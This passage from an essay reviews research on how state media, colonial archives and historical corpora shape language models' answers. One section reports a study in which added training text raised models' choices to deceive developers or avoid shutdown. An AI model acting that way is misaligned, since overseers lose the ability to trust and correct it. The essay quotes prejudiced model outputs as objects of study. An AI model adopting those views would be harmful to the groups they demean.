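The distinction between an official's vocabulary and his opinions may matter less in an archive than it seems. Both usually appear in the same sentence of a district officer's report, so a model trained on the report is exposed to both. The distinction would matter to a developer who hoped to fix the problem by replacing offensive words, because the opinions could remain.

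### Chinese and English answers compared

Nobody outside the companies that make commercial models can retrain them with state media left out. Waight and colleagues therefore relied on the fact that a model draws more on Chinese text when asked a question in Chinese than when asked the same question in English. In the third study, scripted news had affected answers most in Chinese. The effect was also strong in Japanese, which shares many written characters with Chinese, and smaller in English.

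The fourth study applied this to commercial models. GPT-3.5 answered the same political questions in Chinese and in English. The researchers translated the answers so that each pair was in one language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer without knowing which was which. They chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time on other questions, about what guessing would produce.

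The researchers then repeated the comparison on more models, with a language model as the judge. The answer to the question asked in Chinese was more favourable to China 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The gap was wider for each company's larger model. Some models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

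These results fit the idea that state media influences the models, but part of the gap between the languages could come from ordinary Chinese writers, who may be more sympathetic to China than writers in English are. The third study supports the second explanation to some extent, since even general web text made Llama more favourable.

In the fifth study, Waight and colleagues tested whether the gap also appears with questions that real people ask. They used 822 Chinese prompts that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites. The Chinese answers were again more favourable. *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that this happened with nearly 75% of the WildChat prompts for Claude 3 Sonnet and around 68% for GPT-4o.

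In a sample of 98 WildChat conversations about Chinese politics, 46 users wanted the chatbot to write something, such as a school essay, and 29 had a question. A model's official phrasing can therefore end up in an essay under a student's name. If the student posts the essay online, a future model may be trained on it as if it were an independent source.

### A comparison of 37 countries

In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside China. They chose 37 countries, including Vietnam, Poland and Turkmenistan, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of a national language. They asked four GPT and Claude models about each country's leaders and institutions, in that language and in English, and compared the results with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

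Models tended to answer more favourably in a country's national language when its press was less free. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, Claude 3 Sonnet's answer in the national language was more favourable than its English one 75% of the time for countries with the least press freedom, and 54% of the time for those with the most. This makes national sympathy a less convincing explanation for the whole Chinese result, because people in countries with a free press, such as Sweden and Denmark, presumably like their countries too.

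Even so, the comparison shows only a correlation. Countries with little press freedom also differ from freer ones in wealth, in the amount of text they put online and in how well models handle their languages. The researchers ruled out one alternative explanation, that models are just more flattering in certain languages, by asking about the United States and China in each national language. The pattern generally did not appear in those answers. They acknowledge that none of the six studies is decisive alone but argue that state control of the media best explains all of them together.

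A state's speech laws can also make a model cautious about criticising its government, even if the model has not adopted the state's official voice. Osmonbekov's (2026) report for Fortune, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes tests by the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up. The board gave ten commercial models identical requests for political criticism of leaders in different countries. On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning cited criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch in most of its refusals about Thailand and Cambodia. The model seems to have followed these laws even though the user was in Australia, where they do not apply.

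### Results on newer models

The article was in review for almost a year and a half, and by the time it appeared, companies had essentially retired the models it covered. So Waight and colleagues repeated the main tests on models from 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The findings held up in an analysis that added China to the original 37 countries. Messing, one of the researchers, reports that the less free a country's press was, the more favourable models tended to be in its language than in English. The correlation was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Every newer model also gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

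Of nine models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. Messing found phrases from state media, such as "whole-process people's democracy", in its English answers. DeepSeek's developer works under Chinese regulation, so the model's answers could reflect deliberate post-training as well as the text it learned from.

The newer models also completed far more of the memorised phrases than the older ones, but some of this increase may come from changes to the test. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, explains that the researchers now search the whole response for the best-matching passage, not just its beginning. They scored old and new models in the same way, but the new ones could write up to 256 tokens and the old ones only 64, which gave the new models more chances to produce a match. The researchers also told the new models to continue the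 text without comment. The comparison between official and ordinary phrases is more reliable, because each model was tested on both in the same way. Models still completed official phrases at least as often as ordinary ones.

Refusals also complicate the results, because the repeated country comparison left out any question that a model refused in either language, whereas the original included refusals. According to *Cross-National Audit*, another page on the site, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of these questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. DeepSeek's score therefore covers only the questions it answered in both languages, which may have been the less sensitive ones.

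### Three conditions for strong influence

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a large volume of a particular kind of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and used mainly in one country. They think these conditions apply to other institutions as well as state media. As a first check, they tested models on national vaccine schedules, and the results suggest that public health agencies can influence answers too.

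They did not study archives. What follows is an inference from their conditions, and nobody has yet tested it.

Colonial archives clearly meet the condition on phrasing. Clerks copied standard forms, and officials used the same expressions for decades, partly because their superiors expected them. These phrases would be easy for a model to learn.

It is more doubtful that archives contain enough text, since even the transcribed Dutch East India Company papers are tiny beside a modern training corpus. Present-day government text comes much closer. For example, official sources supply 63% of the tokens in the public part of GPT-NL's Dutch corpus. Governments can also deliberately increase the amount of their text available for training. The New York Times' *China wants to shape what the world’s AI knows* reports that China has released large collections of training data from government laboratories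 and state-owned media for anyone to download. Waight and colleagues have no evidence that governments deliberately influenced the models they tested, but they expect governments to try.

British colonial records do not meet the condition on language, because English is the most common language in most training corpora. People in dozens of countries write in it, including historians and novelists from former colonies who reject the officials' view. Smaller languages fit the condition better. In some of them, missionaries and colonial governments printed many of the early books, such as Bible translations and school readers. If little other text in such a language is online, those books could strongly influence a model's answers. Researchers looking for colonial influence in current models could start with these languages.

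A narrow subject can have the same effect as a rare language, because few sources are relevant to the question in either case. Thousands of writers have discussed Amritsar, and most of them were not British officials. But officials may have written nearly everything that survives about a particular East African village in 1910. In the formula, their weight on a question about that village could be close to 1, even if colonial records make up far less than 1% of the corpus.

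The dated language of colonial files may reduce their influence on a model's answers. Words such as "natives" and "insolent" mark a document as old, so a model can learn to associate them mainly with old texts, and a question in modern English is then less likely to elicit them. Chinese state media has no such marker, because its vocabulary is current and has spread to ordinary websites. The same is true of a ministry's press releases or a council's minutes today. Official voice may therefore influence a model's everyday answers more through recent government text than through colonial files, even though readers would notice it sooner in the files.

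## Values of models trained only on historical text

Commercial models are trained on Chinese state media mixed with other text from the web, so Waight and colleagues had to infer its influence indirectly. A model trained only on historical text allows a more direct test because modern sources, such as textbooks and newspapers, have zero weight in the weighted-average formula. If such a model links progress with conquest, it learned the link from text of the period, unless modern material got into its training.

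Asking an ordinary chatbot to speak as a Victorian is a weaker test than questioning a model trained only on historical text. In *History LLMs*, the economic historians Göttlich, Loibner and Voth point out that no prompt can make a model forget later events. They compare such a model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget that the Second World War followed.

Official text is only part of these models' training data, which also includes novels, sermons, newspapers and medical books. Nearly all of it was printed, so a district officer's handwritten letter from 1910 would not be included. The results therefore show what a model learns from a period's printed text, and only indirectly what it learns from a state's records.

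### The main models

TimeCapsule probably comes closest to a test of training on official text. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026, *TIMECAPSULE*) trained it from scratch on 136,302 documents dated 1800 to 1875, most of them British. Parliamentary and legal documents make up 37% of the collection, counted by document, not by word. That is more than twice the share of periodicals, the next largest category. The model has 1.2 billion parameters and can only continue a text, not answer questions.

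*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a larger model with 7.24 billion parameters, trained on English text from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98% of the tokens come from Institutional Books, the Harvard library release. Hansard supplies 0.36%, and trial reports from the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, supply another 0.07%. The true share of official text is higher than these two figures combined, because the Harvard volumes include government publications that are not counted separately.

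In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They believed it was the largest model of its kind in April 2026. They do not say how much of the training data is official text, such as patents and case law.

Göttlich and Loibner also work on Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion parameters each. According to a summary on the developer site daily.dev, the versions are trained on text ending in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. Researchers could ask each version the same question and see how the answers change across a war or a depression.

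*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) differs from the others because most of its training text comes from a people under foreign rule. Kocur trained three small models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918, when Austria, Russia and Prussia (later Germany) ruled most of the Polish lands. About 94% of the scanned documents are issues of periodicals. Some of the Russian Empire's official text is missing from the training data because it was badly scanned and partly in Cyrillic. Kocur's filters rejected documents with too many Cyrillic letters, which removed bilingual gazettes from the period of Russian rule.

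| Model | Parameters | Dates of text | Size of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsule | 1.2 billion | 1800–1875 | 16 billion words |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1700–1913 | 54 billion tokens |
| talkie | 13 billion | to 1930 | 260 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | to 1913–1946, in five versions | 80 billion tokens |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 47, 107 and 349 million | 1800–1918 | 3.1 billion words |

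### Modern influences

Later text can get into these corpora when documents are misdated. The 13-billion-parameter model talkie can give some information about the Second World War and the United Nations, and an earlier version could describe Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. TypewriterLM correctly gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic, and an early version described the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

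Luo and colleagues traced both of TypewriterLM's answers to probable sources in official publications, *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882, and the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. The catalogue date for a continuing series can be the year it started, so later volumes could pass a filter meant to stop at 1913. Official text is especially prone to this error because governments publish so much in long series. The Ranke-4B team is more cautious. A member explained in a forum exchange that they drop documents with doubtful dates and use the latest date when there are several (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025).

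Such leaks seem to be rare. Luo and colleagues tested several historical models on 1,744 events, and none showed knowledge of more than 0.9% of the events after its cutoff. This is partly because the models recall little even about earlier events. TypewriterLM gave a fully correct answer for at most 6.2% of the events before its cutoff, and TimeCapsule gave none.

Attitudes that leak into a historical model from later text are harder to recognise than leaked dates. Luo and colleagues warn that social values from after 1913 may also have entered their model, and that someone would have to elicit and judge its answers to find them. If a historical model gives a tolerant answer, a researcher can't easily tell whether it came from a reformer of 1910 or a much later congressional journal.

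Post-training can also add modern influence. Levine and colleagues first taught talkie to converse using examples from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate its answers, trained talkie to get higher ratings, and finished with conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After the process, the earlier version answered in lists, like an online article.

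Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM's example conversations. A modern model helped to write the questions, but the answers could use only words from a pre-1913 source passage, plus common words such as "the". This makes TypewriterLM's conversational version cleaner than talkie's for studying values. Luo and colleagues asked it what words such as "coach" and "railway" meant, which shows whether it uses their old senses, but they did not test its values, for example by asking it about empire.

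### Word associations in Caribbean newspapers

Researchers measured prejudice in colonial print before anyone trained a chatbot on it. In *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents*, Borenstein, Stańczak and colleagues (2023) studied a collection of about 5.9 million sentences from English-language Caribbean newspapers. Most of the newspapers date from 1770 to 1876, and some are from the Danish colony of St Croix. Settlers and merchants, not officials, wrote most of them, and much of the text is advertising.

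One of their methods uses word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, or vector. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. To find out whether the newspapers connect women with family more than with careers, the researchers first calculate, for each word w about family or careers,

s(w) = average similarity of w to female words − average similarity of w to male words

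They then compare the two sets of words:

d = (average s for family words − average s for career words) / standard deviation of s over both sets

A value of d near zero means that the text connects both subjects equally with women and men. In the newspapers, the connection between women and family grew stronger over the period.

Embeddings also reflect words that merely appear near a person, so Borenstein and colleagues separately collected the adjectives that describe people. For each group g and adjective w they calculated the pointwise mutual information:

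PMI(g, w) = log [ p(g, w) / (p(g) · p(w)) ]

The association score between an adjective and a group is zero if they appear together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they appear together more often. The newspapers tended to call white men "brave" and "ingenious" and non-white men "active" and "tall". They used "beautiful" and "pretty" more often for white women and "elderly" more often for non-white women. A study of gender alone would not have shown that the usual gender stereotypes appeared only for white people.

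The researchers also scored how pleasant the adjectives were. Those associated with non-white women had the highest average of any group, and those associated with non-white men had the lowest. Borenstein and colleagues suggest that the women's score was high because of advertisements selling them or hiring them out, in which an agreeable manner raised the price. Complimentary language in these newspapers can therefore be evidence of slavery, which a developer would miss by searching only for hostile language.

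Some of these comparisons are based on small samples. The software identified about 601,000 people but classified only 8,525 of them as non-white, including 1,548 women. It treated everyone as white unless the text marked them otherwise, and it mistook some ships for women. When an author checked 56 people by hand, about 80% of the labels were right. The embedding tests used names of countries in place of race because the researchers had no list of common non-white names from the period.

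Still, the researchers trained their embeddings five times to see whether the results were stable, and compared several ways of handling scanning errors. Most studies that measure values in historical language models have not run as many checks.

### "Progress" and "empire" in TimeCapsule

Grigorian and Yaghoobian also began by counting words. Their corpus contains about 218 million masculine pronouns and 43.7 million feminine ones, a ratio of 4.99 to 1. The imbalance is plausible, since the software found 4.9 men for every woman in the Caribbean newspapers, and the ratio was about 3.5 to 1 in the VOC wills that Luthra and colleagues annotated. But the count covers only TimeCapsule's training text. Someone would have to count pronouns in the model's output to learn whether it reproduces the imbalance.

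The count of place names is less convincing. India appears 110,859 times, more than any European country except England and France, and Grigorian and Yaghoobian interpret this as a sign of the corpus's imperial outlook. Their table also gives each of the ten places a "percent of total", but the percentages add up to 160.9 and they do not explain what the total is. It cannot be the number of place-name mentions, because London's count and its 23.1% share imply a total of about 642,000, while the ten places alone have more than a million mentions.

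The raw counts look odd as well. London appears 148,223 times in a corpus of 16 billion words, or about once every 108,000 words, which is very rare for mostly British text. The year 1851 appears more than twice as often. Perhaps the place-name counts come from only a sample of the corpus. The ranking of places may still be right, but the percentages are not reliable enough to quote.

Grigorian and Yaghoobian chose fifty terms connected with civilisation and empire and plotted TimeCapsule's vectors for them using t-SNE, which turns long vectors into points on a flat picture. "Progress" appeared near "dominion", "conquest", "empire" and "missionary". In a plot from BERT, an older model trained on modern text, it appeared near "improvement", "invention" and "machine". The researchers conclude that the advance of civilisation and imperial rule meant almost the same thing in Victorian print.

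This fits what historians know of the period, but the plot is weak evidence. A t-SNE plot can change with its settings and preserves large distances poorly. The fifty terms were chosen for their connection with empire, which gave "progress" many imperial words to land near, although BERT placed it elsewhere among the same terms. BERT also differs from TimeCapsule in size and design as well as in the age of its text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the Victorian corpus.

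Another of their results has a similar problem. They measured how far the vector for "time" points towards "factory" and away from "nature", and got 14.15 for TimeCapsule, the Victorian model, and 6.67 for BERT. They interpret this as a connection 2.1 times as strong in TimeCapsule. But this raw measurement grows with the length of a model's vectors, so unless the researchers first put both models on the same scale, the ratio may only reflect a difference in vector length.

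Even a reliable plot would show only which words appear in similar contexts. A Victorian critic who wrote that conquest was not progress would use the two words together, just as a supporter of empire would. To find out whether a model favours conquest, researchers need to look at what it writes.

### Prejudice in generated text

Kocur gave two of the Polish models the opening "The Jewish question in Galicia", a phrase newspapers of the time used about the Austrian-ruled province. The 107-million-parameter model continued with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The 349-million-parameter model wrote something more like a statistical report. It put the number of foreign Jews in Galicia at about 700,000 but three lines later gave 82,000 as the number of all Jews there.

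The second continuation is milder but possibly more misleading, because a reader might take it for a real report. The model had learned how demographic writing sounds without learning the figures. That isn't surprising in such a small model, and Kocur's cleaning software had also dropped lines containing about half of the digits in the scanned text.

When the opening was "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model continued with a birth notice and other harmless items. The contrast with the prompt about "the Jewish question" shows that the model can produce prejudiced text but does not always do so. However, each continuation is a single random sample, and the phrase "the Jewish question" already treats Jews as a problem, so a model of the period could hardly continue it without taking up the debate on the terms of the time.

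Kocur therefore also ran a broader test, in which the 349-million-parameter model continued 2,577 openings from documents that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group. Using a word list, Kocur found that 320 of the continuations (12.4%) mentioned such a group. Kocur read 32 of these in random order and judged 3 to be prejudiced.

The overall rate of prejudice on neutral openings is then roughly

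0.124 × 3/32 ≈ 1.2%

With so few readings, the result is consistent with anything from about 0.4% to 3%. The estimate also assumes that the word list found every mention of a group. It is rough, but more informative about the model's ordinary behaviour than the two striking samples. It suggests that most of what the model writes is free of open prejudice, although a calm report that leaves out the people it concerns would also pass this test.

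Five modern language models also judged 301 of the continuations, using Kocur's written definition of prejudice. The strictest labelled 39.9% prejudiced and the most lenient 6.3%. Much of the research on models' values relies on automated judges, so other studies may have the same problem. Reading the other 288 continuations by hand would have taken a modest amount of work and narrowed the estimate considerably.

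The samples from TimeCapsule are even harder to interpret. Given the word "computer", the model wrote about an enlarged and diseased lung. Grigorian and Yaghoobian explain this as a chain of Victorian ideas, from calculation to mortality statistics to disease. But about 7% of the corpus's documents are medical, and a model given an unfamiliar word may just produce a kind of text it was trained on. They would need many more samples to distinguish these explanations.

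They also showed two scholars of English twenty passages, half written by the model and half genuine, including extracts from parliamentary reports. One scholar recognised all of the model's passages. The other took 40% of them for human writing, and accepted a dull passage about a country parish because it was "boring as hell so most likely authentic Victorian". Each scholar also mistook at least 40% of the genuine passages for the model's. This is only anecdotal evidence from two readers, but it fits the idea that routine prose is easy for a model to imitate. It does not show whether the model reproduces the writers' opinions.

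### Moral questionnaires

A more systematic approach is to give every model the same questions about right and wrong. For *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote 5,104 such questions, based on moral dilemmas and on existing surveys of people's morals and worldviews. They used the answers to score each model on 19 dimensions of value. They built models for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, using 38 gigabytes of historical text. More than two thirds of that text comes from the Pile of Law, a collection of legal documents, so official text makes up a larger share of this corpus than of any other described here.

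Qiu and colleagues further trained Llama 3 on documents from each century, but Meta had already trained it on the modern web, so the resulting models did not learn only from historical text. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that these models have a limited ability to reflect historical changes in values, and the modern text is a likely reason. The main experiments test whether methods for aligning AI can follow or predict the models' changing scores, so those results do not describe what a nineteenth-century model values.

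The questionnaire would be more useful with models such as TypewriterLM or Ranke-4B, but its wording would need to change because historical models can misread modern terms. When asked when the Berlin Wall fell, Kocur's largest model answered 1896 and described a building that collapsed and killed a crown prince. Models could similarly misread "human rights" or "decolonisation", and researchers might record the confusion as a moral view.

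Luo and colleagues found that the style of test questions affects a model's score even when the subject is familiar. They selected questions about timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, from a common-sense test and rewrote some of them in older prose. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the score of GPT-2 XL, an early model trained on web text, fell from 48.2% to 41.2%. A moral questionnaire in modern English would probably put historical models at a similar disadvantage.

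Testing the values of a model trained only on historical text requires a fair comparison. Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design but trained on web text, and used the pair to compare knowledge, language and arithmetic. If they gave both models the same moral questions many times each, differences in the answers would be much easier to attribute to the age of the text. To isolate the effect of official text, a developer could train two copies of TimeCapsule, one with the parliamentary and legal documents and one without.

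### The dispute over unfiltered output

Grigorian and Yaghoobian defend leaving TimeCapsule's prejudices in place, a principle they call "archival honesty". Someone who wants to study how Victorians justified empire needs a model that reproduces the justification. Training it to refuse or disapprove would replace the historical record with present-day values. The researchers see such models as tools for scholars and artists, and do not want them widely deployed as chatbots.

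Kocur takes a similar view but focuses more on how people access the models. Researchers can download the Polish models with documentation and a content warning. For a public chatbot, Kocur recommends a filter and a visible explanation of what the model is.

The Ranke-4B team plans what daily.dev calls a responsible access framework, and Luo and colleagues promise safety warnings and guardrails in future public releases. So the people who build these models mostly do not argue for giving everyone unfiltered answers without explanation.

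talkie is the hard case because anyone can chat with it online. In an essay for the Canadian history site Active History, Polay, Farr and Jack, in *The Archive is Not a Toy*, report asking it whether it would let a Black professor teach its child. It answered that it would not, because Black and white people should be kept separate. In another answer it called women intellectually inferior to men. The three doctoral students, two in history and one in computer science, object that a casual user would take these as the views of 1930 in general, when they come from a printed record that white, male and elite writers probably dominated.

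This objection also applies to "archival honesty". Grigorian and Yaghoobian concede that their corpus under-represents working-class and colonised people and knowledge passed on by word of mouth. Leaving the output alone is honest about what the corpus contains, but an archivist would also tell a reader who made the records and who is missing from them. A sentence from TimeCapsule or talkie has no such description. Luo and colleagues are more careful when they write that TypewriterLM reflects "one possible 1913 worldview". At the workshop that Göttlich and colleagues organised in Zurich, a speaker named Ahmad similarly argued that such models condense the archives that happened to survive and may reproduce colonial hierarchies.

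Levine and colleagues chose works published up to the end of 1930 because these were in the public domain in the United States. Duvenaud said on a podcast that this date carried "almost zero legal headaches". They used English because they are native speakers and checking the data requires close familiarity with the documents. Representing the people of 1930 mattered less to them than seeing how well a model can anticipate events after its cutoff, and how far it can generalise to things it has never encountered, such as writing a computer program.

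The team behind talkie warns that it can produce offensive output. According to Polay and colleagues, the team at first avoided guardrails because they would skew the model. The essay reasonably replies that the choice of text had already skewed it, as had the use of Claude to rate talkie's replies. After the release, the team added a separate model that hides questionable messages behind a button marked "Show it anyway".

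This filter screens for offensive content but does not address whose views are missing. A courteous paragraph on the benefits of colonial rule would probably pass. Polay and colleagues suggest a better warning, that the content is probably incomplete and at best a narrow perspective on the past. They also criticise talkie for lacking the usual guardrails in post-training. This criticism fits less well with their main argument, because guardrails would make talkie more polite without adding the missing views, and users might then think that 1930 was more tolerant than it was.

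They make a stronger case when they ask the team to publish its list of sources and to design such models with archivists and historians. Farr met Levine and Radford five months before the release and asked what the corpus would leave out and how they would acknowledge those gaps. She recalls that they showed only vague interest and considered the questions outside their scope. The team has since said it intends to work with historians on later versions.

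Levine and colleagues also planned to make talkie much larger. In April 2026 they hoped to release a GPT-3-level model that summer, and estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text. Adding other languages was a high priority, partly because it would bring in a wider range of perspectives. More languages would help, but the training data would still lack text that was never printed or scanned.

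More text would not solve the problem on its own, because a chatbot gives one answer at a time. Its training text almost certainly includes *The Souls of Black Folk* (1903) by W. E. B. Du Bois, a Black professor. But if most of the relevant text favours segregation, the most probable answer will favour it too, just as the most probable death toll for Amritsar was the official one. The etiquette manuals used in post-training may have pushed the answer further towards segregation. Developers could show users more of the range of views by generating a thousand answers to the same question and reporting how many defended segregation and how many opposed it.

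## Colonial and dated framing in general-purpose models

Most people use general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, in which colonial records are at most a tiny part of the training text. These models can still describe colonised people much as colonial writers did, but it is much harder to show that archives are the reason.

### Small amounts of text

The best evidence that a small share of a corpus can affect a model's judgements comes from research on text about AI rather than archives. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model behaves worse when trained on a lot of text about badly behaved AI. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. The models then answered questions that offered a choice between an action developers would want and one they would not, such as deceiving them or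 avoiding shutdown. The researchers had generated training documents to match some of the questions but not others.

| Training text | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| 1% added about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| 1% added about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

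Adding 1% was therefore enough to change the answers greatly, at least in one direction. But the added text was much more focused than an archive would be, averaging nearly 2,800 documents per matching question.

The documents about bad behaviour had a small effect, possibly because the web already contains many stories of that kind. Nobody has tested this with archives, but colonial records might similarly have little effect on a model whose training corpus is already full of imperial travel books, and more effect on subjects that the rest of the corpus hardly mentions.

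### Dated names

The vocabulary of old text might also influence a model. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which training on outdated bird names gave a model a nineteenth-century persona. They found that other ordinary-looking datasets can have similar effects, often in several models, though these effects tend to be modest and do not always recur.

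*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a possible explanation. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. An old name is a clue to which character is speaking. As an invented example, suppose that nineteenth-century writers are 18 times as likely as modern ones to use a certain name, and that the odds of a nineteenth-century speaker start at 1 to 1,000. If each such name were an independent clue, one would raise the probability of a nineteenth-century speaker to about 2%, two to 24%, and three to 85%. Fine-tuning is not literally this calculation, but the example shows how a few consistent clues could outweigh a strong expectation of a modern speaker.

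Colonial place names and ethnic labels could work in the same way. "Batavia" for Jakarta, "Salisbury" for Harare and "Hottentot" for the Khoikhoi of southern Africa all suggest a writer from the colonial period. If a museum fine-tuned a chatbot on answers containing such terms from its old catalogue, the chatbot might begin to answer other questions in an older voice, though this is untested. The effect could be weaker than with bird names, because modern historians also write "Batavia" when they discuss the Dutch East India Company. It could also be weaker in pretraining, where these terms usually appear in documents that are recognisably old or about the past, so the model is less likely to connect them with its own answers.

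A model can adopt the voice of a past period without treating that period's beliefs as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) describes fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, using 300 example answers for each. The model identified itself as the right character 98.4% of the time. The researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether the model represents a statement as true. On a scale from 0 for a typical false statement to 1 for a typical true one, fine-tuning raised the score of the period's false beliefs by only 0.05. When the model was made to state one of these beliefs and then challenged, it defended the belief 14.2% of the time.

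A more intensive method, which also trained the model on a description of the character's worldview, raised the rate of defence to 62.3% and the probe score by 0.124. The depth of the change therefore depends on the training. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may measure something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

An old-fashioned voice is also weak evidence that a model has learned from old documents, since it could come from modern historical novels. In *Chronologic* (2026), Underwood, Qiu and colleagues tested how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Commercial models wrote better period answers than models trained only on historical text, but no model was fully persuasive.

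### Captions of colonial photographs

In *‘We can see a savage’*, Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues (2025) looked directly for colonial framing by asking an AI system to describe photographs of "human zoos". Historians use this term for exhibitions in Europe and the United States, from the 1870s to the 1930s, that put colonised people on show in zoos, parks and world's fairs. The people shown had often been taken from their homes by force.

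The researchers tested only one system, version 6 of the image generator Midjourney, which can also caption pictures. In July 2024 they uploaded 134 photographs that were already common online. Midjourney's moderation filters rejected 34 of them. The researchers collected 20 captions for each of the other 100 and coded words and phrases in these 2,000 captions, basing the codes on postcolonial theory and on histories of how exhibitors presented the people on show.

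| Code | Examples of what it covers | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural erasure | Naming the wrong culture, calling traditional clothing "rags", presenting an exhibition as a festival | 1,090 (54.5%) |
| Essentialism | Broad labels such as "tribal", loincloths that are not in the picture | 832 (41.6%) |
| Othering | "Savages", "exotic", "primitive" | 568 (28.4%) |
| Infantilisation | Calling adults children, describing captives as playing | 535 (26.8%) |
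| Dehumanisation | Describing people as animals or objects | 221 (11.1%) |

A caption could receive more than one code, and 202 captions received at least three. The team generated another 1,839 captions to look for further themes but excluded them from the rates.

One photograph shows six people from the Congo, aged 18 to 31, standing with James Harrison, the game hunter who took them to London in 1905. Midjourney labeled these six adults "children" and Harrison their "caretaker" and "teacher". Belgian visitors at the 1958 Brussels exposition fed a Congolese girl over a fence, and one caption described this as a scene of inclusivity.

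Some of the codes are very broad. Describing people as dancing when they are not counts as cultural erasure, and describing them as smiling can count as infantilisation. Captioning software probably makes similar mistakes about photographs of Europeans. The study has no comparison set, such as photographs of European villagers from the same years, so it does not show how much more often Midjourney misdescribes colonised people than Europeans. The first author did the coding, and Alenichev and colleagues acknowledge that some of the codes are subjective, especially infantilisation and othering.

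Calling a person an animal is harmful regardless of what a comparison would show. The rates for the other codes are better evidence that these descriptions are common in Midjourney's captions than that colonial photographs specifically cause them. The researchers also chose photographs that were probably in Midjourney's training data, so the results may not apply to an archive's unpublished pictures.

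### Tracing a framing to its source

Alenichev and colleagues found strong similarities between Midjourney's captions and the exhibitions' original descriptions. They say they can only speculate about how the ideas got from one to the other, and their suggestions include diaries, newspapers, scientific articles, museum labels, jokes and present-day racism. Only some of these would be in a state or colonial archive.

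One of the closest matches between AI captions and an original description came from a photograph of people from Cape Lopez, in modern Gabon, whom exhibitors put on display in Buffalo in 1901. Both the original and the AI captions used the word "savages". But the original caption was printed on the picture, and Midjourney seems to have responded to it. At least part of the resemblance may therefore come from the printed caption rather than from Midjourney's training.

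Other captions included the phrase "in the style of" or the code Midjourney users type to set the shape of an image. These fragments suggest that the system learned partly from prompts written for AI image generators. Some of its "exotic" and "mysterious" scenes could therefore come from prompts written in the 2020s. The caption about inclusivity also sounds more like modern publicity than a colonial report.

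The weighted average of sources from the discussion of official voice shows why an audit of answers cannot settle the question. Suppose that colonial records use a demeaning description 60% of the time, as do old novels, travel books and newspapers, while present-day web pages use it 10% of the time. The two models below differ only in where they learned about the past. (These numbers are also invented.)

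| | Mostly from old books and newspapers | Only from colonial records |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of colonial records | 5% | 20% |
| Weight of old books and newspapers | 15% | 0% |
| Weight of present-day web pages | 80% | 80% |
| Demeaning answers | 20% | 20% |
| Demeaning answers without the colonial records | 17.9% | 10% |

An auditor who saw only the answers would measure a rate of 20% in both models. Removing the archive would halve the rate in one model and barely change it in the other, but the auditor could not tell which is which.

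Post-training is another possible source, because its example conversations have their own slants. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) examined the training text of OLMo 3, an open model. In a sample of the text for the first stage of post-training, less than 3% of documents leaned left or right, but of those, 3,289 leaned left and 523 right. If a finished model criticises or defends empire, the attitude could have come from pre-training or post-training.

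### Persistence through post-training

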